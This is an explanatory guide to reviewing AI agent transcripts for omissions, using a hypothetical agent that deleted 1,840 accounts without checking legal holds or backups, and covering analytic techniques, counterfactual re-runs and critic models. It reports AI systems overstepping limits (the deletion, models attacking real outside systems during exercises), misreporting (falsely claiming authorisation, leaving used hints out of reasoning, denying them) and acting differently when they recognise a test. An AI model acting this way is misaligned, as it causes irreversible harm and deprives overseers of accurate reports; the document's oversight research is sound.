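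| Assumption | Support in the log | If it is wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer with no web login is inactive | None | Active customers have lost their accounts | Look up a sample in the app's records |
| The login table is complete for all 24 months | None | Some people who use the website look inactive | Count logins for each month and look for a gap |
| The company is free to delete any inactive account | None | It has destroyed records it had to keep, or lost track of money it owes | Ask the legal and finance teams |
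| Somebody can undo a mistake | None | The losses are permanent | Restore one account from the backup |

The second assumption is new, because the earlier lists covered whether the agent had consulted other sources but not whether the source it used was complete. If the company changed its login system 18 months ago and the old records didn't transfer properly, regular users of the website could be among the deleted customers.

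Step 4 helps with the first assumption. Web logins may have been a good measure of activity until the company launched its app, and whoever wrote the instruction may still think they are. A reviewer who asks "When did this stop being true?" is more likely to remember the app than one who asks only whether the query was correct.

Writing this table might take 20 minutes, while testing the assumptions could take a few hours, mostly getting access to other systems and waiting for colleagues. Almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said many analysts consider structured techniques too slow, especially for short deadlines. Advocates reply that using them early saves time later in editing and settling disagreements with colleagues. That seems plausible for a deletion, where finding a bad assumption beforehand takes far less work than rebuilding customers' accounts.

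There is little evidence that the assumptions check works. Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 intelligence papers from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council. Eighteen showed some use of a structured technique, and only one was built around an assumptions check. The papers that used techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes, but several of those techniques consist of writing alternative scenarios, which almost guarantees a wider range. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for broader questions, and the review did not measure whether the papers proved accurate. Artner and colleagues present the review as a pilot and don't generalise from it.

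They also found that many National Intelligence Council papers listed their key assumptions at the start but offered no alternatives. Listing an assumption does little good unless someone considers what would happen if it were false.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite explanation. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, set out its eight steps. The analyst lists all the hypotheses and the relevant evidence, then rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis in a matrix, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then drops evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.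 Finally, the analyst tests whether a few critical items drive the result, reports the conclusion and names future signs that could change it.

Suppose a reviewer picks one deleted account and asks why the login table shows no web login for 24 months:

| Evidence | The customer has left | The customer uses only the app | The table missed the customer's web logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table shows no web login | +2 | +2 | +2 |
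| The account is gone after the deletion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The customer ordered something through the app last month | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Test logins on the website appear in the table correctly | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **0** | **−2** |

The first two rows contain all the evidence the agent had, and both fit the other explanations as well as they fit the agent's conclusion.

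If the reviewer hadn't thought of the app, the middle column would be missing and the other two would tie at −2. The tie might suggest that something was wrong, but ACH would not supply the missing explanation. Its first step is to list every hypothesis, and it includes little guidance on how to think of one.

Its scoring rule is also questionable. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The second wins, although almost nothing supports it, because the rule ignores supporting evidence.

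#### Tests with analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 UK intelligence analysts, half of whom had just received a half-day of training in it. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features were in each tribe. They also knew which six features the man had and which six he lacked.

The man did not practise a religion, whereas 90% of the Bango tribe and 10% of the Conda tribe do. This absence is nine times as likely if he is Conda as if he is Bango (a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1). He also lacked high social status, which 90% of both the Conda and the Dengo have, so that absence doesn't help tell those two tribes apart. With all the information combined and the features treated as independent, Conda was the most probable tribe at 46%.

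Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work. The two papers together give these results:

| Result | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' population shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
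| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The difference in average error is not statistically significant, and random answers would have scored 0.33. The analysts trained in ACH were much better at judging which features were informative, but this didn't make their answers more accurate. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the others.

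Defenders of ACH can reply that the analysts didn't use it properly, since only five of the 25 counted just the inconsistent evidence, as the method requires. Dhami and colleagues accept that they tested ACH as trained analysts use it in practice, and that researchers should also test it as designed. They reject the objection that the task was too tidy, arguing that ACH should work better on a tidy task than on messier real problems.

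That finding is good evidence of how well ACH helps people weigh evidence, but it doesn't settle whether ACH helps them find a missing explanation, because the task named all four tribes. Dhami and colleagues summarise an earlier trial that did count the hypotheses people produced. Among its 27 junior engineers, those who used ACH did not consistently produce more hypotheses than those who used one of two other techniques. The trial was small and had no suitable control group, so the question remains open.

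Other trials have not shown a benefit from ACH either. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues) gave 191 law students either instruction in ACH or general information about biases, then let them choose questions to investigate a suspect. Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and only about a third of the ACH group used the matrix. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested 227 participants with evidence of varying reliability, and ACH again did not make their probabilities more coherent. A 2017 review by Coulthart called the evidence for ACH highly credible, but Mandel and colleagues consider that unwarranted because the earlier studies were small and had mixed results.

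A reviewer can still use the matrix to spot evidence that fits every explanation equally well, but the totals at the bottom are not very useful.

### Devil's advocacy

In devil's advocacy, a team assigns someone to study the evidence and build the strongest case against its conclusion, which the team then has to answer. For the account deletion, the advocate would argue that the 1,840 customers were still active, or that the company had no right to delete their accounts. A team can also assign this role to a second model, which raises separate problems.

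The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether an assigned opponent works as well as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Participants considered how much compensation someone should receive, and each learned that two other people shared their preference for a low sum. A third person either agreed or argued for a high sum. In some groups this dissenter appeared sincere, and in others the experimenter had openly asked them to play devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter made the same arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

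The devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. In a 2001 follow-up experiment, Nemeth and colleagues also measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions. They varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion, and the sincere dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, but people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

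Artner and colleagues report similar findings from other academic studies, in which devil's advocacy did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident. A reviewer who rebuts a colleague's half-hearted objections may therefore trust the run more than before.

Some evidence supports the technique. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, a method in which people debate a plan against a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. This comparison covers only two kinds of organised disagreement, and a sincere dissenter might have done better than either.

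In practice, it is better to look for somebody who already has doubts. The company's lawyer, for example, may sincerely think the deletion was reckless and would argue the point without being told to. If nobody has doubts, an assigned advocate is a weak substitute but may still raise an objection that the team can check.

### The premortem

In a premortem, people also criticise a plan, but without having to argue against colleagues. Team members assume that the project has failed and then think of plausible reasons why (Klein, 2007, *Performing a Project Premortem*). This makes it safer for people with reservations to speak up, because everyone has to explain the failure.

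Before opening the deletion transcript, the reviewer could tell a few colleagues: "It is three months from now, and this deletion has turned out to be a serious mistake. What happened?" Each person writes down reasons alone, so that the first answer doesn't steer the others, and then they combine their lists. They might produce something like this:

- A court asked for a deleted customer's records.
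- Customers complained that the app no longer recognised them.
- The finance team couldn't work out whom the company owed.
- Customers whom the company had banned for fraud opened new accounts, because the deletion had removed the record of the ban.
- A small business lost access for all its staff, because the account that had gone quiet belonged to the person who had set up the others.

The first three reasons lead back to faults already on the reference list, and the last two are new. Banned customers can't log in, so a search for inactive accounts is especially likely to include them, which a reviewer going through the agent's steps could easily overlook. The premortem helps because it starts from harm to the company or its customers and works backwards. Each reason then becomes a yes-or-no check, such as "Did the agent exclude banned customers before the first deletion?"

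A much-repeated figure for the benefit of premortems is not supported by the study cited for it. *The premortem*, by Collins, quotes the claim that imagining that an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The cited 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington measured how many reasons people gave for an event and what kind of reasons they were, but did not test whether those reasons turned out to be correct. It also found that certainty about the outcome mattered more than whether people imagined looking back on it.

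If a premortem lengthens a reviewer's list from 10 reasons to 13, the three extra reasons might include the legal hold, or they might all be far-fetched. The 1989 results support telling colleagues that the deletion *has* failed instead of asking whether it might, but they don't show that the method finds 30% more real faults.

Collins describes a later experiment, by Veinott and colleagues in 2010, in which 178 university students used one of several methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. Their confidence then recovered most after they had thought of solutions.

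Lower confidence would help reviewers who trust plausible runs too readily, as many participants in the Microsoft studies did, but only if their confidence fell more for flawed runs than for sound ones. The students assessed a single plan, so their results can't show whether that would happen.

A 20-minute premortem with five people takes 100 minutes of work, not counting the time to check the items it raises. It can probably be shorter. *Improving Planning*, a thesis on the method, tried it with teams of Army cadets who had little time to plan during field exercises. An hour or two of work is worth spending on a one-off deletion that nobody can undo. For an agent that deletes accounts every week, the team could hold one premortem, add the best reasons to the standing checklist, and repeat it only when something changes, such as the launch of an app.

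Reviewers should do the premortem before reading the transcript, while they are still drawing up the reference list. The key assumptions check has to come later because reviewers need to see what the agent concluded. If there is time for only one, the premortem is probably the better choice before an agent starts work, when the team can still add its findings to the instructions. After an agent has deleted accounts, the assumptions check is more useful, because testing whether web logins measured activity will show which customers need their accounts back.

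## Re-running the agent with one thing changed

Legal holds never come up in the transcript of the account deletion. The agent may not have thought of them, or it may have decided, without writing it down, that they didn't apply. It might also have deleted the account even if someone had reminded it. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, and rereading the transcript won't show which one the company needs. A line in the instructions helps an agent that forgot, but an agent that ignores reminders needs software that blocks the deletion of held accounts.

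A counterfactual query asks what the agent would have done had one thing been different, and the reviewer answers it by re-running the agent with that one change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that explanations of an agent's behaviour need this kind of evidence. They point out that someone who labels a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

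A reviewer can ask the agent about the omission afterwards, resume the run from a saved point after adding a mention of legal holds, or change a fact in the agent's environment and see whether it reacts. Asking takes minutes, but the answers are hard to trust.

### Asking the agent afterwards

Xu and colleagues showed that asking an agent what it did works well. Asking why it did something, or what it would have done, is harder, because the record may contain no answer and the agent can still produce a plausible one. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts that Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people also gave sensible reasons for a preference when those reasons had not guided their choice.

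In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The researchers cut the transcripts at chosen points, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted, and sampled many answers.

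The answers depended heavily on the wording. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the exercise's fictional target. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover it. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

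"Did you consider legal holds?" is a leading question of the same kind. The deletion agent could answer that it had, or apologise for forgetting, and either answer might be invented. A better first question is "What did you check before deleting the accounts?", with legal holds mentioned only afterwards.

Asking the agent what would have changed its decision has similar problems. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models are unreliable at describing what changes to a case would change their decision. A reviewer can test such an answer by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation, where it can't see its earlier decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models do better on this test. However, when the prompt guided models to work from a rationale, their answers looked more like human explanations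 and were less faithful to their decisions.

These explanations still have some value. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that they helped people and model judges predict what a model would do in altered cases. Anthropic's researchers say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than re-runs because they have the most experience interpreting that kind of evidence. But in the same assessment, the researchers back away from the company's first account of the incidents, which had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

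An answer is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check. If the deletion agent replies, "The hold column was empty," the reviewer can look for that column in the query results.

### Resuming the run with legal holds mentioned

To test a consideration without relying on the agent's account of itself, the reviewer continues the run from a saved point:

1. **Choose one item.** Take it from the reference list, and decide beforehand what will count as a change. For legal holds, this could be a query to the hold register, or a question to the user about holds, before the first deletion.
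2. **Choose the branching point.** This is usually just before the first action that nobody can undo.
3. **Hold the rest fixed.** Restore the conversation, files, database and model settings as they were at that point.
4. **Use a sandbox.** This is a copy of the systems with no connection to the real ones, so the agent can delete only copies.
5. **Write two versions.** One adds "Some of these accounts may be under legal hold." The other adds a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place, such as "Some of these accounts may predate the new website."
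6. **Sample many continuations of each version**, and compare how often the agent does what step 1 describes.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) holds a run fixed up to one decision because full re-runs are costly and can diverge for unrelated reasons, which would make the comparison harder. Even runs with the same start diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web-browsing agent had chosen and let the agent continue. At the next step, the agent's action matched the one in the original run in only 28% of pairs. The reviewer should therefore compare the first decision that matters, not everything that follows.

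Continuing each version only once proves little, because the agent might act differently next time even if nothing changed. One of the models in Anthropic's assessment eventually recognised that it had entered a real company's system and stopped. When the researchers resumed it from that point, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. Anyone who read only the original transcript would have thought the model more careful than it usually was.

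#### Why the neutral sentence matters

Any interruption may make an agent pause and look around. When Anthropic's researchers started the same model's reasoning with neutral text, it backed away in 14% of re-runs instead of 5.5%. Part of the increase may be chance, but without the neutral version it would have been easy to attribute the whole effect of a more pointed sentence to its content.

Agents also sometimes recover without any correction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took failed runs by agents doing back-office work for a simulated online retailer, replayed the agent's own action at a random step, and let the run continue. The agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time.

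#### Reading the result

Suppose the agent stops to check in 17 of 20 continuations that mention legal holds, and in 2 of 20 that have the neutral sentence instead. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.000003 that chance alone would divide these 19 stops at least this unevenly between two groups of 20. The difference is 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 46 to 87.

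This is strong evidence that the agent knows what a legal hold requires and acts on that knowledge when something reminds it of holds. In the original run, it therefore most likely never thought of them. Only the register can show whether any of the 1,840 accounts was under hold.

Re-running with a reminder added late in the transcript may also overstate how much a line in the instructions would help. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Claude Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it was the last thing the model had read. When the model had taken three turns since the reminder, the model stopped in only 40%. To find out whether a line at the start would work, the reviewer has to put it there and run the task from the beginning.

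Small samples can miss smaller effects. If 8 of 20 runs had stopped when holds were mentioned, and 2 of 20 had stopped with the neutral sentence, p would be 0.065, and the reviewer would need more runs to be confident.

If none of the 20 runs that mention holds stop to check, the true rate could still be well above zero. With no stops in n runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

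For 20 runs this is about 14%. Getting it down to 5% takes 59 runs.

A result of zero also has several explanations. The agent may ignore holds, think they don't apply to this task, or have already checked them without saying so. Mentioning holds can't distinguish between these explanations, but changing the data can, as described below.

#### Count actions, not words

An agent can take up a suggestion in its reasoning without changing what it does. The researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from just before it committed to a harmful plan, adding signs that it was on the real internet. The share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against the original targets stayed at around 45%. As with closed checks, mentioning legal holds is not enough, so a run that does so and then deletes the accounts counts as unchanged.

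The Claude Opus 4.7 incident is the closest real parallel to the legal-hold test, because the model had failed to ask whether it had permission. When the researchers replayed key moments without changing anything, its reasoning questioned ownership and authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs, so the omission was no accident of one run. They then added different pieces of text:

| Text added | Re-runs that acted on the real system |
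|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The registration record works as a control because it adds text about the company but doesn't address permission. The comparison shows that permission affected the model's choice. The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per row. If the last row also had 48, the upper limit on the true rate behind its 0% is about 6%.

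However, the banner and the note state a prohibition, so the model's response to them shows that it would mostly obey one, but not that it would have looked for one if somebody had asked whether it had permission. For the same reason, the sentence in the deletion test should say that accounts *may* be under hold, because "Do not delete held accounts" would test obedience instead.

#### Supplying the missing step

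A reviewer can also insert the missing action itself. Canale and Soulis restored failed runs to the moment before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with a different one and let the same agent continue five times. Their score subtracts what happens without a correction:

repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after replaying the original action

Thirteen models proposed corrections to 62 failures, and the best model achieved an average repair of 51.3 percentage points. Many corrections made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a document or an order. These averaged 41.1 points across 419 attempts, close to the 46.5 points for corrections that redid the faulty operation. In 17 of the failures, the agent had never opened an attached image, and corrections to those runs averaged 50.2 points.

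This is good evidence that many of the failures happened simply because the agents didn't look. The figures don't apply to failures in general, because Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agents repeated and seldom recovered from without help.

In the deletion sandbox, the reviewer could replace the pending delete command with a query to the hold register and show the agent the result. If the agent still deletes held accounts, reminding it to run the query won't be enough.

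### Changing a fact in the agent's surroundings

A mention always risks giving the agent an idea it would not otherwise have had. Changing the data avoids this. Suppose the customer table has a column for legal holds that was empty in the original run. In the sandbox, the reviewer marks five of the 1,840 accounts as held, resumes the run from a point before the agent first queries the table, and checks whether the agent deletes those five.

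The branching point has to be earlier than in the previous test, because if the restored transcript already included the old query results, the table would no longer match the agent's history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about the same kind of mismatch, in which someone fixes an error in the agent's history but not the damage it did in the system.

If the agent keeps the five accounts in most runs, it probably checks for holds without mentioning them. In the original run, it may have seen that the column was empty and continued. If it deletes the accounts every time, it doesn't check for holds, at least not for those recorded in that column. The reviewer should also mark five accounts with something irrelevant, such as a newsletter preference, to check that the agent doesn't simply skip any unusual row.

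Each run should count as one observation, because a single query usually determines what happens to all five held accounts. Twenty runs that each delete all five therefore provide 20 observations, not 100.

Together, the two tests separate most of the possibilities:

| With holds mentioned | With five accounts marked as held | Most likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent checks | It deletes them | It understands holds but didn't think of them | Add the check to the task |
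| No change | It deletes them | It ignores holds or thinks they don't apply | Block the deletion of held accounts in software |
| No change | It spares them | It already looks at the column without saying so | Require it to record what it checked |
| The agent checks | It spares them | It notices holds in the table, and a mention makes it look further | Name the register that it should consult |

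*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results and replays the search from that step, which shows whether the agent's later behaviour depended on that document. A reviewer could use this to find out whether a source the agent opened made any difference.

### Shopping agents that stopped looking too soon

The clearest example of moving from reading transcripts to changing the agent's surroundings is *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, September 2026), a benchmark for agents that shop online. It uses nine simulated marketplaces. In each task, exactly one product met all of the user's requirements and was best on every stated preference. Agents faced each task twice, once in a neutral shop and once in a shop that used eight common commercial practices, such as sponsored listings and prices that initially leave out part of the cost. The products, their true prices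 and the best choice stayed the same. Agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral shops and 17.3% of runs in the shops that used these practices.

To find out why, the researchers read 200 randomly chosen transcripts and noted recurring faults. They treated this reading as exploratory and tested each suspicion by re-running the agent with one thing changed.

Agents often seemed to stop searching after comparing a few visible products. The researchers therefore moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Agents then looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45 of 60, and bought it in 48, up from 0. Greater visibility can't account for most of the increase in purchases, since agents had looked at the product in 45 runs before the move and never bought it.

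Some agents also appeared to favour one of the user's two preferences, although the request ranked neither above the other. The researchers swapped their order in the request. Of the products it had inspected, the agent chose the one that best met the first-stated preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

Other agents seemed to decide before they knew the full price. The researchers turned off every commercial practice except delayed pricing, and one model, GPT-5.6-Terra, made a worse purchase in 35 of 60 runs. In all 35, it bought the product whose full price appeared late.

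The first of these faults is an omission, and it was most damaging in large shops. With 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product in 90% of neutral runs. In the shop with commercial practices, the agent stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and never found the best product. A reader of one of those transcripts would see the agent compare several suitable products and buy one, with no sign that a better one was on a later page.

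Li and colleagues then gave the agents a fixed statement of the user's request and a tool for checking whether the search was complete before they bought anything. This raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success in the large shops from 0% to 80%. Giving the same guidance as plain instructions raised it only to 13.3%, which is further evidence that adding a line to the instructions may not fix an omission.

The rates don't show how often agents fail on real websites. Li and colleagues made sure the promoted products were never the best choice, and several tests used only tens of runs.

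### Influences that models leave out of their reasoning

Researchers developed many of these methods to study a related problem, in which a model uses a piece of information but leaves it out of its reasoning. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt, such as text suggesting a particular answer, could sway a model even when its written reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic gave reasoning models misleading hints and checked whether the models acknowledged them. According to the summary in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), they did so as little as 25% of the time for some types of hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that some models denied having seen a hint they had used.

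Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models and examined 10,506 cases in which the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. A reviewer who sees only an agent's messages would therefore miss much that appears only in its full reasoning.

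Both figures are rough. Young searched for keywords, including common words such as "source" and "pattern", which a model might use without referring to the hint. Some models might also have chosen the wrong answer without any hint. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) uses a more careful procedure, in which a model quotes every passage that refers to the hint, then judges whether the tested model ignored, noticed or used it. A reviewer could adapt this to decide whether an agent really considered legal holds.

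#### Searching for unmentioned factors automatically

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that affect a model's decisions. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In their system, a model reads a sample of the applications, but not the decisions, and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, the system writes two versions of each application that differ only in that factor, and compares the decisions.

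Because each application supplies a pair, the system uses McNemar's test instead of Fisher's. Let b be the number of applications that the model accepts only with the factor present, and c the number that it accepts only with the factor absent. If the factor has no effect, b and c should be about equal, and in large samples their difference is measured by:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The system reports a factor if the difference is statistically significant and the model cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where its decision flipped. Because the system tests many factors, it divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of factors tested.

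In one example, a sentence about religious affiliation changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The system also found effects that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as a preference for applications written in a formal tone. When the researchers told a model to apply a bias secretly, the system caught 85% of those biases.

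Twenty runs would be too few to detect an effect of 3.7 points. The legal-hold test can be much smaller because it is meant to detect an agent that changes its behaviour in most runs.

The study also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors because the edited applications also differed in other ways. For example, a sentence about legal holds might also suggest that the company is being sued, which could make an agent more cautious about everything.

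#### Resampling within the reasoning

Other researchers have changed the reasoning itself. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares continuations that keep a given sentence with continuations in which the model writes a new one in its place. If the outcomes differ, the sentence affected the result. Estimates of this effect become unreliable when fewer than about ten of the new sentences differ in meaning from the original.

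*Thought Branches* (2025) adds that a model often regenerates an idea after the researcher removes it, so one deletion may not be enough. The paper therefore counts how many removals are needed before the idea stops reappearing.

These methods start from a sentence already in the transcript. They suit cases where an agent mentioned legal holds and then dropped the subject, because the reviewer can test whether the mention had any influence. The reviewer has to supply the sentence if the agent never mentioned legal holds.

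### What can go wrong

A re-run can test a consideration only after someone has named it. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their system finds only factors that a model or a person has suggested. Re-running the agent would not have revealed that the company owed its customers 30 days' notice unless someone had already thought to ask about notice.

Rewinding is also difficult. To re-run the deletion, the reviewer needs a copy of the database from before the accounts were deleted, and the agent never confirmed that the company's backup could be restored. The emails the agent sent and the replies it received can't be undone, so the sandbox has to imitate them.

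A copy that seems perfect can still behave differently from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. When they saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

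It may be impossible to repeat a run exactly when the model runs on a provider's servers. The reviewer should at least run some continuations with nothing added. If the agent checks for holds in most of them, though it did not in the original run, either that run was unusual or the restored copy differs from the original in some way that matters.

Each consideration tested adds 20 runs, so testing eight takes 180, including 20 for a shared neutral sentence. With eight tests, the threshold for significance should fall from 0.05 to about 0.006, which the legal-hold result would still easily meet. Re-runs are most worthwhile when the company will use the agent again and has to choose between changing its instructions and restricting what it can do. Whatever the re-runs show, the company still has to compare the deleted accounts with the hold register.

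Finally, the agent may notice that it is in a test. Anthropic rebuilt one of its security exercises as a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In all of those runs, it correctly treated the systems or people it encountered as fake in its reasoning. The researchers therefore can't be sure how far the results apply to real systems. The deletion agent might likewise notice that nobody has placed an order in the sandbox since Tuesday, decide the accounts aren't real, and delete them more freely. Resuming a real run reduces this risk, because most of what the agent has read is genuine. The reviewer should still search the new reasoning for remarks about tests or simulations, and report those runs separately.

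## Using a second agent to look for what the first one missed

A second agent may point out considerations that nobody thought to test by re-running the first agent. How well it does this depends on what information it has and what the reviewer asks it to do.

| Arrangement | What the second agent sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The task and the first agent's transcript | Reports faults in the run |
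| Independent solver | The task and the same systems, but not the transcript | Does the task itself, so that the reviewer can compare the two runs |
| Debate | The task, the transcript and a defender's replies | Argues before a human judge that the run left something out |

### A critic that reads the transcript

For the account deletion, a critic could work like this:

1. The reviewer gives a second model the instruction, the company's procedure and the full transcript.
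2. The reviewer asks it which steps, risks and questions the run left out. For each one, the critic has to name the missing action, the system involved and the possible harm.
3. The critic searches the log for each item and drops those that it finds there.
4. A person checks the remaining items with the company's records and staff.

The critic would probably report the missing backup test, because the procedure requires one. It might also think of legal holds, which are common knowledge in data management. It is unlikely to report the app-only customers unless it reads something that shows the company has an app. The critic also starts from the same three orderly steps that mislead human readers, and models have trouble noticing gaps too.

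#### Finding missing lines with the original at hand

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, June 2025) tested the easiest version of this problem. Each of 14 models received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to code. A simple program could solve every task by comparing the two versions.

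Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1 score, 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on number sequences but only 30.9 on code changes, where the best score by any model was 40.0.

Three of the models also looked for lines that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code, and their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average. But the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and would have stood out in a poem or a program, which may explain some of the difference.

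When Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" at each gap, the three models' scores rose by an average of 41.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code changes rose from 35.7 to 64.9. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which relates pieces of text to each other, has nothing to process where text is missing. The result fits that explanation, although the marker also shows where the gaps are.

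Those scores are now out of date. The leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still has 2025 models in its top four places, so it doesn't show how 2026 models perform.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well a model can review transcripts. Their models had the complete document to compare with, but nobody has a complete version of the deletion run.

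#### Finding missing entries without the original

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on a task closer to a critic's job. The models reviewed lists of English words that share a meaning, without seeing the complete lists. The correct lists came from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. For each of 240 lists, the researchers made one version with two wrong words added and one with two right words removed. The reviewing model could add or remove words.

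| Reviewer | Planted additions caught | Planted omissions caught | Words wrongly added to each correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught planted additions about six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The largest model found more omissions, but it also added about five times as many words to lists that were already correct. Some of these added words may be synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the last column probably overstates the errors.

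A second test avoided that problem. GPT-5.1 saw 15 words, a rule such as "has at least eight letters", and a list of the words that supposedly satisfied it. It could find any omission by checking the 15 words one by one. It caught 94.3% of planted additions and 63.6% of planted omissions, but it also removed words from 64.0% of correct lists and added words to 54.4% of them. Subtracting these false alarm rates leaves 30.3 percentage points for additions and 9.2 for omissions, with a 95% interval for omissions of −1.3 to 19.7.

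The subtraction is somewhat harsh because GPT-5.1 had to name the right word to get credit for an omission, while any word it added to a complete list counted as a false alarm. But someone who relies on a critic needs to know how likely a reported omission is to be real, and GPT-5.1 reported omissions in more than half of the complete lists.

#### Why an omission is hard to challenge

Suppose the critic could ask an expert who always knows whether a given step belongs in a sound run. If the deletion agent had emptied an unrelated mailing list, the critic could ask about that step and learn that it was wrong. But asking about every step in the transcript would not reveal that the agent should also have checked legal holds. The critic would have to think of legal holds itself before it could ask about them.

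Chen and colleagues conclude that no reviewer, human or machine, can certify that nothing is missing without either considering every candidate or having some outside measure of completeness. Such a measure could be as simple as knowing that the procedure has 12 steps when the log shows 11. This leaves open that reviewers may notice some omissions, even if they can't rule out others. The study didn't test reviewers who were given a list of categories to cover or the number of missing entries, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that either might narrow the gap.

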